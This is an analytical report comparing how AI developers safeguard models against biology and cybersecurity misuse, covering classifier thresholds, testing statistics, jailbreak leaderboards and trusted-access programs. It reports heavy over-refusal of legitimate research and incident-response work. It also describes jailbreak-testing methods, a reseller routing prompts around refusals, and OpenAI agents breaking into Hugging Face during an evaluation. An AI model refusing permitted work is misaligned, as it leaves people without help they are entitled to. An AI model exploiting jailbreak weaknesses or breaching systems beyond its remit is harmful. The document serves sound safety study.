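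A developer can also reduce the harm a false positive does to users. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a less capable model, whose answer is better for the user than a refusal. If that cuts B in half, the developer should block at half the odds that a request is harmful. This makes a wide margin easier to justify for people whose questions the weaker model can handle, but it helps less for a professional biologist who needs the stronger one.

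M should include only the harm that a block would have prevented. If an attacker can get the same help from another model, failing to block the request adds little harm. For this reason, Anthropic treats some searches for software flaws as low-risk when other models can find the same flaws.

### Many small losses

A high cost per miss justifies a low threshold for blocking, but the total damage also depends on the number of misses. In the example, the developer misses 0.05 harmful biology requests a day at an average cost of $10 million each, and 100 harmful cyber requests a day at $5,000 each. The damage comes to $500,000 a day in each domain.

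The two domains can therefore need very different thresholds but deserve the same investment. Halving the share of misses would save $250,000 a day in either one. A developer that considered only the worst possible outcome would put all its effort into biology and overlook an equally large total loss from many smaller cyber incidents.

The biology figure is much less certain, though. The chance that a missed request contributes to a disaster could easily be 100 times lower than the example assumes. An average miss would then cost $100,000, the threshold would rise to 1 in 100,000, and the developer should allow the average biology request. Nobody has the data to tell which figure is closer. Cyberattacks happen often enough for people to observe their cost, so a developer has a better chance of choosing a sensible threshold for cybersecurity.

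Developers have to decide how serious each kind of mistake is relative to the others, even if they never put a dollar figure on it. To choose a threshold for their cyber classifiers, Kramár and colleagues gave the false positive rate on ordinary prompts a weight of 50 and the miss rate a weight of 5. They gave the false positive rate on harmless security prompts a weight of only 2, because they considered it acceptable to block these occasionally. They explain the weights by saying that real attacks are very rare (the paper says "true negatives", evidently a slip).

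These weights apply to rates, and because attacks are rare, a miss rate of 1% involves far fewer requests than a false positive rate of 1%. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, weights of 5 for misses and 50 for false positives imply that a single miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a single false positive on an ordinary prompt, even though the weight for false positives is ten times as large. If attacks were as rare as harmful biology requests are in the example, the same weights would imply a ratio of 100,000. A developer that copied them from cybersecurity to biology would therefore be making a different judgment about harm, perhaps without noticing.

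The low weight on security prompts is also a choice about which users should put up with mistaken blocks for the sake of a safety margin. Security professionals are a small part of Google's traffic, just as biologists are a small part of Anthropic's. Blocking either group too often barely changes the overall error rate, so a developer has to decide separately how many mistaken blocks are acceptable for its professional users.

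### What a clean test can establish

Rarity also makes it hard to measure a safeguard's miss rate, the share of harmful requests it fails to block. Suppose a developer tests a safeguard on n harmful requests and it blocks them all. If the tests are independent and the true miss rate is m, the chance of this result is (1 − m)ⁿ, or about e^(−m × n) when m is small. This chance falls to 5% when m × n is about 3, so the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 3 ÷ n.

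A safeguard that passes 300 tests without a miss could still have a miss rate of 1%. BioTIER's most dangerous set has 249 questions, so a model that refused all of them could still miss up to about 1.2% of similar questions. Under OpenAI's standard for biology, even one failure in 100,000 is too many. To show that a safeguard does better than that, OpenAI would need more than 300,000 tests without a miss.

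Whether a developer needs such a low miss rate depends partly on the number of attackers. If a developer received one harmful biology request a day and wanted no more than one miss in ten years, it would need a miss rate of about 1 in 3,650, which takes about 11,000 tests without a miss to show. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, it would expect a miss about every 270 years. If a developer received 2,000 harmful cybersecurity requests a day and accepted ten misses a day, it would need a rate of 0.5%, which takes only 600 tests without a miss to show. To show that it would have no more than one miss in ten years, it would need 22 million such tests.

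The bound holds only if the tests are independent, which they often aren't. Marshall and colleagues asked each model every BioTIER question ten times, but ten replies to the same question reveal much less than replies to ten different questions. Failures also cluster by subject. Most models answered all 12 questions on one of BioTIER's most dangerous topics, and a test that left out that topic would have missed the problem. Language models can easily produce 300,000 variations on a few hundred questions, but the variations would have the same gaps as the original questions.

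The test requests also have to resemble what real attackers would send. Before building their final system, Cunningham and colleagues offered rewards to people who could get past an earlier version. No participant found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that got answers to all eight target questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Expert testers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, though it took substantial effort and automated tools. The participants' failure was therefore little evidence that experts would fail too.

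For the same reason, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts is not a miss rate. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious weakness. The attempts were not independent, because testers learn from their failures, and an attacker who finds a weakness can reuse it and could then succeed on nearly every request.

Real traffic would be a better guide to real attackers, but misses are hard to find there because the classifier has not flagged them. In the worked example, a random sample of the requests that the classifier allowed would contain about one miss per 20 million requests in biology and one per 200,000 in cybersecurity. Even 200,000 requests are far too many to read by hand, but a developer could have another model do most of the reading and send the suspicious ones to people.

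Cyber developers can therefore learn much more from actual misuse. At 2,000 harmful requests a day, a new kind of attack may show up in their records within hours. Biology developers could wait months for a single example, so they have to rely on experts to imagine what an attacker would ask. They can easily measure false positives because legitimate biology requests are plentiful, but they can barely measure the miss rate, which matters more to them.

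### How common real misuse is

An accident at Anthropic produced the closest thing to a public count of harmful biology requests. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

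When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search for harmful biological content in everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse.

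This fits the pattern in the worked example, where nearly every biology alarm is false. The 3 ÷ n bound is safer to apply to people than to exchanges, and with zero cases among 50,000 contractors, the rate could still be as high as about one dangerous person in 17,000. Applying it to all 133 million exchanges would put the base rate below about one in 44 million, but exchanges by the same person are not independent. Sonnet 5 may also have missed some misuse, and people doing paid work for Anthropic are not typical customers. The search covered only biology, so its results can't be used to compare biology with cybersecurity.

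Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged 0.05% of queries, which gives a rough ceiling on the share of ordinary customers' queries that are harmful. The harmful queries it caught were at most 0.05% of the total, and probably a tiny part of that. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the same figure as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", although Cunningham and colleagues' paper counts all queries. The difference is negligible if harmful queries are rare enough, but neither source reports how many of the flagged queries were harmful.

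Account bans are a much broader measure. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months, according to its *Transparency Hub* (2026). The company does not break these bans down by domain, and they include people who used Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. About 398,000 users appealed and 42,000 of them won, but the share of successful appeals isn't the error rate for the bans, because many people who are wrongly banned may never appeal.

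Anthropic publishes request counts for one kind of abuse, the use of Claude's answers to train competing models. Between May and July 2026, it attributed more than 151 million such exchanges to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. Its accounts of biological and cyber misuse describe selected cases, which it says are not typical. Neither the count nor these cases show what share of biology or cybersecurity requests is harmful.

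The cases suggest that harmful requests are more common in cybersecurity. They include several groups that broke into organizations and stole data, mostly for money or espionage, while Anthropic did not claim that any of the scientists in its biology cases meant harm. History also suggests that few biologists want to cause harm. Transformer notes that despite the large number of trained biologists, the deadliest biological attack in modern US history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. David Manheim, who founded a nonprofit that works on risks to humanity's survival, told Transformer that "most people don't want to do terrorism".

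But harmful requests may not be as rare as attacks. Some people who would never have managed to build a weapon may still ask how, and AI could make more of them capable of trying. A single project can also generate many requests. The researcher who used Claude to study bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with it, so one such person would completely change the biology base rate in the worked example.

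The base rate also depends on the safeguards themselves, because people who expect a refusal go elsewhere. Anthropic found that a service reselling access to AI models sent biology prompts that Claude would probably refuse to a competitor's model. The service's developers wrote an automated test that failed if such prompts reached Claude. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards than the models that attackers did use. A model with strong safeguards may therefore receive fewer harmful requests than a weaker one, and a larger share of the people it blocks will be innocent.

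A developer could estimate its own base rates by having experts read a random sample of requests from each domain. If harmful requests were as common as in the cybersecurity example, a sample of 30,000 would probably include about three harmful ones. In biology, the experts could read 3 million requests, find nothing harmful, and still be unable to rule out a base rate of one in a million.

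## How accurate and how robust current safeguards are

Developers see too little real misuse in their traffic to measure safeguards well, so most published figures come from test requests written by researchers. In these tests, the safeguards on leading models block a lot of legitimate work in both biology and cybersecurity, and the best of them withstand common jailbreaks in both. Comparing their performance across the two domains is much harder because few tests measure both in the same way.

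### Mistaken blocks in biology

*BioSecBench-Refusal* has 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 that hide a hazard in the attached data. One routine task is for an AI agent to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as someone developing an antivenom might. One hazardous task is a request for help producing a protein described in a file, and the agent would discover that the protein is a toxin only if it analyzed the file.

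The team tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. It ran some of them with two different agent programs, which let a model open files and use tools, for a total of 16 combinations of model and program. Each combination attempted every task three times, for 5,136 runs in all.

The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, and those that refused many of one kind also tended to refuse many of the other (correlation 0.91). The team concluded that the safeguards were mostly reacting to wording, since even the hazardous tasks contained some technical terms that a filter might recognize.

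The team wrote the tasks in a way that made this result likely. The routine tasks are full of words such as "pathogen", and the hazardous ones avoid obvious warning signs, so any filter that judges a request by its wording will flag many routine tasks and pass many hazardous ones. An attacker who describes a project openly would be easier to catch. The test therefore shows how such filters fail, but its figures of 1% to 62% do not estimate the share of real attackers they would stop.

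The 74% includes both mistaken and deliberate refusals. The team does not consider these routine tasks perfectly safe, and a developer that wants to keep advanced virology from the general public would refuse some of them on purpose.

Most refusals came from filters outside the model. With GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4%. When asked to judge whether a task was hazardous instead of carrying it out, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. The gain was small, and the filters had blocked so many tasks that few were left for the models to judge.

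*BioSecBench-Refusal* did not include Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. In an independent test, seconds0 gave the model 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from academic subjects. The classifier blocked 43 (36%), including all the high-school biology questions and 73% of the virology questions. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reported that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent tests affected by the safeguards.

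In August, Anthropic narrowed the classifier and reported that biology-related fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead, had fallen by about 85% in its own tests. That figure covers all biology-related fallbacks, including any that were justified. A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the 85% more narrowly, as the drop in how often the classifier mistakenly fires on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine.

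Neither figure shows how many mistakes remain. An 85% cut would leave about 14 of every 100 harmless questions blocked if the launch classifier had blocked 90, and 6 if it had blocked 40.

Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research, but it published no miss rate. Retraining may have made the classifier better at telling requests apart, as Anthropic says, but a more lenient classifier would also produce fewer fallbacks. Outsiders would need the miss rate before and after the change to know how much of the 85% reduction in fallbacks came from each.

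### Mistaken blocks in cybersecurity

Saebo and colleagues gave ten models three separate tasks for each of the 430 vulnerabilities in *CyberDualEval*: finding and explaining the flaw, writing a proof of concept, and writing a working exploit. They classified 587 requests as safe (all 430 explanations and the 157 lower-risk proofs of concept) and 703 as risky (the other 273 proofs of concept and all 430 exploits).

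Seven of the models were closed, meaning people can use them only through a company's service. Five refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, hardly ever refused anything.

The five strict models stopped every risky proof of concept by refusing all proofs of concept, including the 157 that would give an attacker little help. GPT-6 Astra did best on the team's overall measure because it refused only five requests to find and explain a flaw. But a simple rule that allowed all such requests and blocked everything else would have done slightly better. Claude Opus 5.5 was much stricter and also refused about half of the requests to find and explain a flaw.

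The two other closed models were no better at distinguishing higher-risk proofs of concept from lower-risk ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93% of the lower-risk ones but only 76% of the higher-risk ones, the opposite of what its developer would want. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the lower-risk ones and 13% of the higher-risk ones.

When a model works as an agent, the safeguard also has to intervene early enough. Astra stopped immediately in 863 of its 865 refusals, while Opus 4.8 processed nearly 247,000 tokens on average before it was stopped. In 12 cases that a simple count of refusals would treat as successes, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had left a working proof of concept or exploit in its workspace before the refusal.

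Users can't always fix a mistaken block by explaining why they want help. For a subset of 50 vulnerabilities, Saebo and colleagues added ordinary explanations of the user's reasons. Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, but the share of safe requests it accepted fell from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%, depending on the explanation.

Mistaken blocks can also hurt defenders during a real attack. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When Hugging Face asked leading models to help it respond, they refused critical defensive work, according to Saebo and colleagues. Hugging Face switched to open-weight models that it ran itself.

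Fable 5 wasn't in this test either, so most of the evidence about its cyber safeguards comes from Anthropic. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards, and it gave Fable 5 a larger safety margin than any earlier model. When the model returned in July after the US government's restrictions, it had the new classifier Anthropic trained in response to the Amazon researchers' report.

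The new classifier blocks the technique in that report more than 99% of the time. This figure covers only one method, which Anthropic already knew about, so it doesn't show how often the classifier catches other attacks. Anthropic didn't say how many more ordinary coding requests the new classifier blocks.

Fable 5.1 reversed part of this in September. Anthropic told users of its coding tool, Claude Code, to expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session, partly because the model is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities. Part of the improvement therefore came from a policy change. In July, Anthropic often meant to block requests to check a program for flaws, but in September it meant to allow them.

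Anthropic had commercial reasons to make the change. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

### Which error rates can be compared

Anthropic reduced mistaken flags by 85% for biology and 60% for cybersecurity, but these figures don't show that its biology safeguards are now more accurate. Fable 5 started with nearly all biology blocked, so Anthropic had more mistakes to remove. The company also measured the biology reduction on harmless elementary questions and the cybersecurity reduction per coding session.

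The outside tests are easier to put on a common scale. Saebo and colleagues use Youden's J, which is the share of safe requests a model answers plus the share of risky requests it refuses, minus 1. A perfect safeguard scores 1, and one that refuses everything or refuses at random scores 0. *RefusalBench* (2026) uses this measure to compare 19 models on biology prompts, because a high refusal rate can mean either that a model recognizes danger or that it refuses almost everything.

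GPT-6 Astra scored 0.724 on the cybersecurity test. Nearly every combination in *BioSecBench-Refusal* would score below 0, because it refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. But on BioTIER, a biology test whose dangerous questions are openly worded, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the restricted questions and answered 76.3% of the harmless ones. That gives it a score of about 0.73, close to GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity score.

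The two biology tests therefore differ far more from each other than BioTIER does from the cybersecurity test. Whether the researchers hid the hazard affects the score much more than whether the request was about biology or software. The scores can be used to compare models within one test, but not to rank the domains.

In both domains, filters outside the model do most of the blocking. They accounted for 99.5% of the 5,614 refusals by closed models in the cybersecurity test and for most refusals in *BioSecBench-Refusal*. The models might have refused some of these requests themselves, but the filters usually intervened first. For legitimate users in both fields, a safeguard's accuracy therefore depends mostly on the accuracy of its filters.

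### What classifiers cost

Anthropic described its current type of classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* in early 2025. The training starts from a constitution, a set of written rules about which content is harmful and which is harmless. Researchers have a language model generate examples from the rules, then train the classifier on them. To change what the classifier treats as harmful, they rewrite the rules and retrain it, as Anthropic did for Fable 5's biology classifier.

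In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against an unprotected Claude model and 4.4% against one protected by classifiers. According to Timm and colleagues, Anthropic put classifiers of this type on a public model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced its own layered safeguards with ChatGPT Agent two months later. Both companies were mainly concerned with biological and other mass-casualty weapons at that point.

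The version of the classifiers tested in early 2025 increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%, so the classifiers would have made up about 19% of the total. A year later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the classifiers against bioweapons came close to 5% of the total cost of running some models.

The 2026 system from Cunningham and colleagues uses a probe to screen traffic for the large classifier. It needed about one-fortieth as much computation as a system that ran a large classifier on every exchange, and it blocked a smaller share of queries than the 2025 version.

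Running costs probably don't make safeguards much harder to build in one domain than in the other. A biology classifier has to process each request to determine whether it concerns biology, and most don't, so its cost depends mainly on the developer's total traffic. Security agents can produce very long sessions (Saebo and colleagues allowed up to 5 million tokens for each job), but the cost of running the model also rises with session length, so the classifier's share of the total cost need not change much.

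Research takes the larger share of the effort. Anthropic spent several weeks revising Fable 5's biology classifier, and developers have to do that work separately for each domain.

### How well safeguards resist jailbreaks

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard is the broadest public comparison of jailbreak resistance. Timm and colleagues prepared 1,500 attack variants by combining common, mostly public methods. A program chose 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester put together the other 500. The team tested models against these variants in five domains, including biology and cybersecurity.

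Each domain had 72 harmful requests. Half asked for specialized technical content that experts had judged hard to pass off as legitimate, and half were less technical but plainly harmful. A variant counted as a universal jailbreak in a domain if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%). To save money, the team tried every variant on eight requests per domain, tried the more successful ones on another 24, and used the full set only for variants that had worked at least half the time in both rounds.

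The main test covered Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. The team also tested three older models. The table compares the results for biology and cybersecurity.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | No universal jailbreaks | No universal jailbreaks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No universal jailbreaks | No universal jailbreaks |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | More resistant than in cybersecurity | Less resistant than in biology |
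| Grok 4.5 | None among the expert's variants | Universal jailbreaks found, at an estimated $24 each |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (older) | No universal jailbreaks | No universal jailbreaks |
| GPT-5.5 (older) | No universal jailbreaks | No universal jailbreaks |
| Grok 4.3 (older) | 10 among the expert's variants | About as many as Grok 4.5, or fewer |

Of the 1,000 random variants, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one of the five domains, and 18 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the expert's 500 variants, 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini.

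The team also estimated what an attacker using the team's tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak by random search. The average was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that the $58 attack produced harmful information in every domain, but the technical report requires the attack to be universal in only one domain. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the team estimated that an attacker would have to spend more than $14,000, if such a jailbreak exists.

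The results for the Claude and GPT models can't show which domain has stronger safeguards, because the test found no universal jailbreaks in either. They also don't prove that the models are secure. Although none of the 1,000 random variants tested succeeded, up to about 0.3% of such variants could still work. The team's methods allow more than 100 million combinations, so there could be 300,000 universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also left out more expensive kinds of attack, and it describes the test as a minimum standard.

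The results for Grok and Gemini suggest that biology safeguards are stronger, but part of that difference may come from the grading. The team used language models to classify whether each attack had worked, and checked the classifications against human judgments of 600 responses. The models missed about a third of successful jailbreaks in biology but only 11.4% in cybersecurity.

That difference matters because a variant must score at least 75% to count as universal. If the graders missed a third of successes for every biology variant, one that worked on all 72 requests would score only about 67%. A cybersecurity variant could reach the threshold by working on about 85% of requests. The graders can't have missed that many every time, since ten biology variants did pass on Grok 4.3, but the test probably still undercounts universal jailbreaks more in biology. Timm and colleagues found that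 grading errors didn't affect how the models compared with one another, but their argument doesn't extend to comparing domains, because the error rates differ a lot between them.

Grok's ten universal biology jailbreaks disappeared between versions 4.3 and 4.5. Grading errors are a less likely explanation, because the same graders assessed both versions. However, a variant counts as universal only if it works on at least 54 requests, so if the ten had barely met that threshold on Grok 4.3, a small improvement could have pushed all of them below it.

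The test may also be a better guide to misuse in biology than in cybersecurity. The models could only write text, which is mostly what a novice with a biology question would want. An attacker breaking into a network might instead have an agent run tools for hours, and FAR.AI did not test safeguards under those conditions.

### What expert testers and developers report

The UK AI Security Institute measures robustness by how long its experts need to find a jailbreak. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow category of biological misuse. He was illustrating how much robustness varies between domains in the same model, but he compared biology with other harmful categories in general, so the example doesn't show how cybersecurity compares.

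Davies also said that every model remained vulnerable. More capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but he attributed a 40-fold improvement to companies' targeted investment in measures such as separate classifiers and additional training. If he is right, developers can't expect biological or cyber safeguards to improve much just because their models become more capable.

Anthropic reports its results by severity, using a proposed scale that rates cyber jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how much effort they take to use, and how easily attackers could find them. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned tests from two outside organizations, as well as automated testing by the security company Gray Swan. It found no evidence of a jailbreak at the highest level, Critical, but this doesn't rule out less serious ones.

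Anthropic expects some minor jailbreaks to succeed and uses the safety margin to limit the damage. For example, if a classifier blocks both exploit writing and routine searches for known flaws, a weak jailbreak might get the model to do the search but not write an exploit. Anthropic considers the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 by the end of June minor. According to the company, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing center, agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

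The margin therefore links the two kinds of measurement, since blocking more legitimate requests can improve a model's jailbreak results. GPT-5.6 Sol yielded no universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test, but it refused about 44% of the safe requests in Saebo and colleagues' later cybersecurity test. There is no matching figure for safe biology requests, so even for Sol it is unclear whether robust safeguards lead to more refusals of safe requests in biology or in cybersecurity.

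Jailbreak tests start from requests that a model normally refuses, so they can also miss harmful requests that the model simply answers. Claude Opus 4.8 also had no universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity, yet it accepted about a quarter of the higher-risk proof-of-concept requests without any jailbreak. In biology, again without a jailbreak, it usually answered 10 of the 12 questions on one of BioTIER's most dangerous topics.

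### Easier to protect, or better protected?

The changes in Grok and Davies's point about investment both fit the view that biology safeguards are ahead because developers have worked on them more. But neither rules out that biology is also easier to safeguard. A developer that can eliminate the known biology jailbreaks in one update may have tried hard, or the problem may have been fairly simple.

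OpenAI's record makes it less likely that cybersecurity safeguards are inherently much weaker than biological ones against common attacks. FAR.AI found no universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in GPT-5.5 less than five months after OpenAI first launched a model with its stronger cyber safeguards. That is well under the year Gleave allows, so OpenAI seems to have caught up quickly, at least on this test.

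Cybersecurity safeguards may have benefited from earlier work on biology, because a developer can reuse much of the software that runs classifiers and the methods for training them. A company that starts on both domains at once would then take longer to protect whichever domain came first. This would make a head start in biology look like evidence that biology is easier, even though some of the early work served both domains.

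A controlled comparison could separate the two explanations. A developer would train one classifier for each domain, starting from the same model and spending the same amount on computing and expert time. The developer would set the thresholds so that both classifiers wrongly blocked, say, 5% of requests from professionals whose work is close to the decision boundary. Testers would spend the same number of hours attacking each classifier, using harmful requests of similar difficulty. People would check the automated grading in both domains.

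The developer would need to repeat this with larger budgets. If the cybersecurity classifier started out weaker but caught up with more work, the current gap would mostly reflect biology's head start. If it stayed weaker at every budget, or matched the biology classifier only by wrongly blocking many more professionals, cybersecurity would be the harder domain to protect. The result could also depend on the 5%. Biology might do better with a wide safety margin and worse with a narrow one, because its middle range is so hard to judge.

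An easier option would be to compare safeguards of the same age. OpenAI's layered biology safeguards were a year old in July 2026, and its stronger cyber safeguards will be a year old in February 2027. Testers could attack the models from those two dates with the same methods and the same amount of expert time. They would have to measure how many hours attacks take instead of counting universal jailbreaks, because FAR.AI's test already finds none in OpenAI's models. The cyber safeguards would still benefit from what OpenAI had learned from biology, so if they did worse, their later start would not explain it well.

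Outsiders could run most of the comparison by age, but they can't adjust a company's classifiers to block equal shares of legitimate requests. They would have to measure the share each classifier blocks and report it next to the jailbreak results. A developer could set the thresholds, and it already has both classifiers, the expert testers and the real traffic it would need.

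## Verified users and barriers outside the model

Even the best classifier can't always identify a user's intent from the request alone. A penetration tester and an extortionist can ask for the same help with the same hospital's network, so developers have started checking who their users are. These checks work differently for biologists and security professionals. The obstacles that attackers still face after getting a model's help also differ between biology and cybersecurity, and they affect how good the model's safeguards have to be.

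### How trusted access works

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It later added tiers for people willing to do more to prove they defend computer systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The company now calls the program Daybreak and offers two tiers, Blue and Red.

Individuals applying for OpenAI's trusted cyber access program must pass an identity check that includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a paid account and a hardware security key, a small physical device for signing in. OpenAI rejects anyone under 18 and doesn't offer the program in every region. Organizations apply separately, describing how they plan to use the models and accepting extra terms.

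Blue users get fewer refusals from two of OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The flagship, Astra, applies its standard safeguards to Blue users and relaxes them only for Red users.

People can lose individual access if they turn off the required security settings or no longer have a suitable key. They then have to fix the problem, verify their identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI's support staff can't overrule a rejection or explain the checks behind it. The company also removed some Blue users after finding a technical error in its verification process, and told them to reapply.

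Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organizations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, though reviews currently take longer |
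| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, for up to 25 users | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Applicants for Red Team Access must provide evidence of their work. A company's own testing team must document the company's security program and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. An outside testing firm can cite a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm with neither must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers, and supply a recent contract, test report or client reference.

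Approval doesn't remove every restriction. Anthropic prohibits extortion and mass destruction of data in all three tiers. It normally keeps members' data to check for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access if it sees policy violations. Members still run into false positives. In an email to one member, Anthropic (2026) explained how to report a mistaken block for staff review.

An attacker who stole a member's account would gain its privileges. Anthropic's September report on misuse describes criminals who stole an API key, the credential that lets software use a model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Anthropic requires members who use such keys to replace them at least every seven days, so a stolen key would stop working within a week. From December 15, 2026, even Defense Access members will no longer be able to use long-lived keys.

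Security professionals who join the program get no extra help with biology, because Anthropic's biology safeguards stay on in every tier. Biomedical organizations can apply to use Claude Mythos for their own work. RAND's Steph Guerra recommends this kind of managed access over blanket bans. In an interview with RAND, she cited existing systems that protect people's privacy by controlling who can use human genome data.

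Trusted access makes a safeguard easier to build by giving professionals a separate way to get help. The classifier for the general public can then block all exploit writing, or all advanced virology, without assessing each user's reason for asking. The developer must instead decide whom to trust, which is easier for some professions than for others.

### What credentials can prove

Most people who work with dangerous pathogens do so at a university, company or government laboratory, usually one with a biosafety committee. A developer can verify the institution once and rely on it to identify its own scientists. Security researchers, however, may be self-taught and work alone. Anthropic accepts individuals only for Defense Access, including bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, and volunteers who maintain open-source software. A freelance penetration tester who wants help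 writing exploits would have to apply as a firm and meet the requirements for firms.

Institutional checks also suit biology because the main threat developers worry about there is novices, who probably can't get a research institute to vouch for them. Many cyber attackers are already skilled, and some could pass the same certification exams as honest testers.

Small biology companies can be hard to verify. Suppose three people start a company that designs protein drugs on computers and pays a contractor to do the experiments. They handle no pathogens, so they may have no biosafety committee, and they may not have published anything yet. If their work involves toxins, they need help that developers restrict. A newcomer to security can build a public record by finding and reporting flaws, sometimes within weeks, but a biology startup may take years to produce a paper or a drug that an outsider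 can check.

State-linked researchers create the opposite problem, because they have excellent credentials. Anthropic disclosed five biology projects in September 2026, and in each case it suspected that the researchers had ties to a government or military in a country it had banned, had deliberately hidden their location and identity, or both, according to an NBC News report quoted by Common Dreams. Anthropic didn't name the institutions, partly because it was uncertain what the researchers were trying to do, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Checking staff IDs beforehand is very unlikely to have revealed a purpose that Anthropic couldn't establish by investigating.

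A developer can exclude whole countries, as Anthropic does, but this also shuts out honest scientists who live there. It wouldn't catch a secret weapons program in a country the developer allows, where the institution that vouches for the researchers might be running the program.

Credentials can mislead in cybersecurity too. Anthropic has caught commercial spyware vendors misusing Claude, and these companies could presumably show company records and experienced staff. However, a system's owner can confirm that they agreed to a test, whereas nobody can vouch for how a virology experiment will eventually be used. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that their tests are authorized, but a general promise doesn't prove that the owner of a particular system agreed.

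Identity checks for a small group of trusted users also do little about misuse through ordinary accounts. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that in the summer of 2025, after OpenAI had upgraded ChatGPT, hundreds of people asked it about poisons and biological weapons, and experts considered some of the answers dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the accounts.

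Gleave doubts that bans currently achieve much, because people can buy access through resellers. He told The Cognitive Revolution that everyone he knows in China has a Claude account, even though Anthropic doesn't allow accounts there. He would require a minimum deposit, which makes each new account more expensive without making users reveal who they are. In either domain, that would discourage an attacker who needs a new account every week. It would matter less to someone who can get everything they need from one account before the developer notices.

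### When safeguards block responders

After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the company's staff first tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and exploit code, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

Accounts differ on who was refused. According to the show notes for Gleave's interview, OpenAI had to use an open-weight model for its investigation because closed models wouldn't help. Hugging Face's own account makes clear that the models refused its own responders. The company didn't name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, from DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

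Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The analysis took hours rather than the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had faced fewer restrictions than its defenders did, because OpenAI had been running them without the classifiers it uses on public products to measure everything the agents could do.

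Trusted access can help with emergencies like this only if the defender already has it. Anthropic's Defense Access now covers incident response, but a company that applies after discovering a break-in could wait longer for approval than Hugging Face needed for the whole analysis, even if Anthropic meets its two-day target. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose in advance a capable model they can run themselves.

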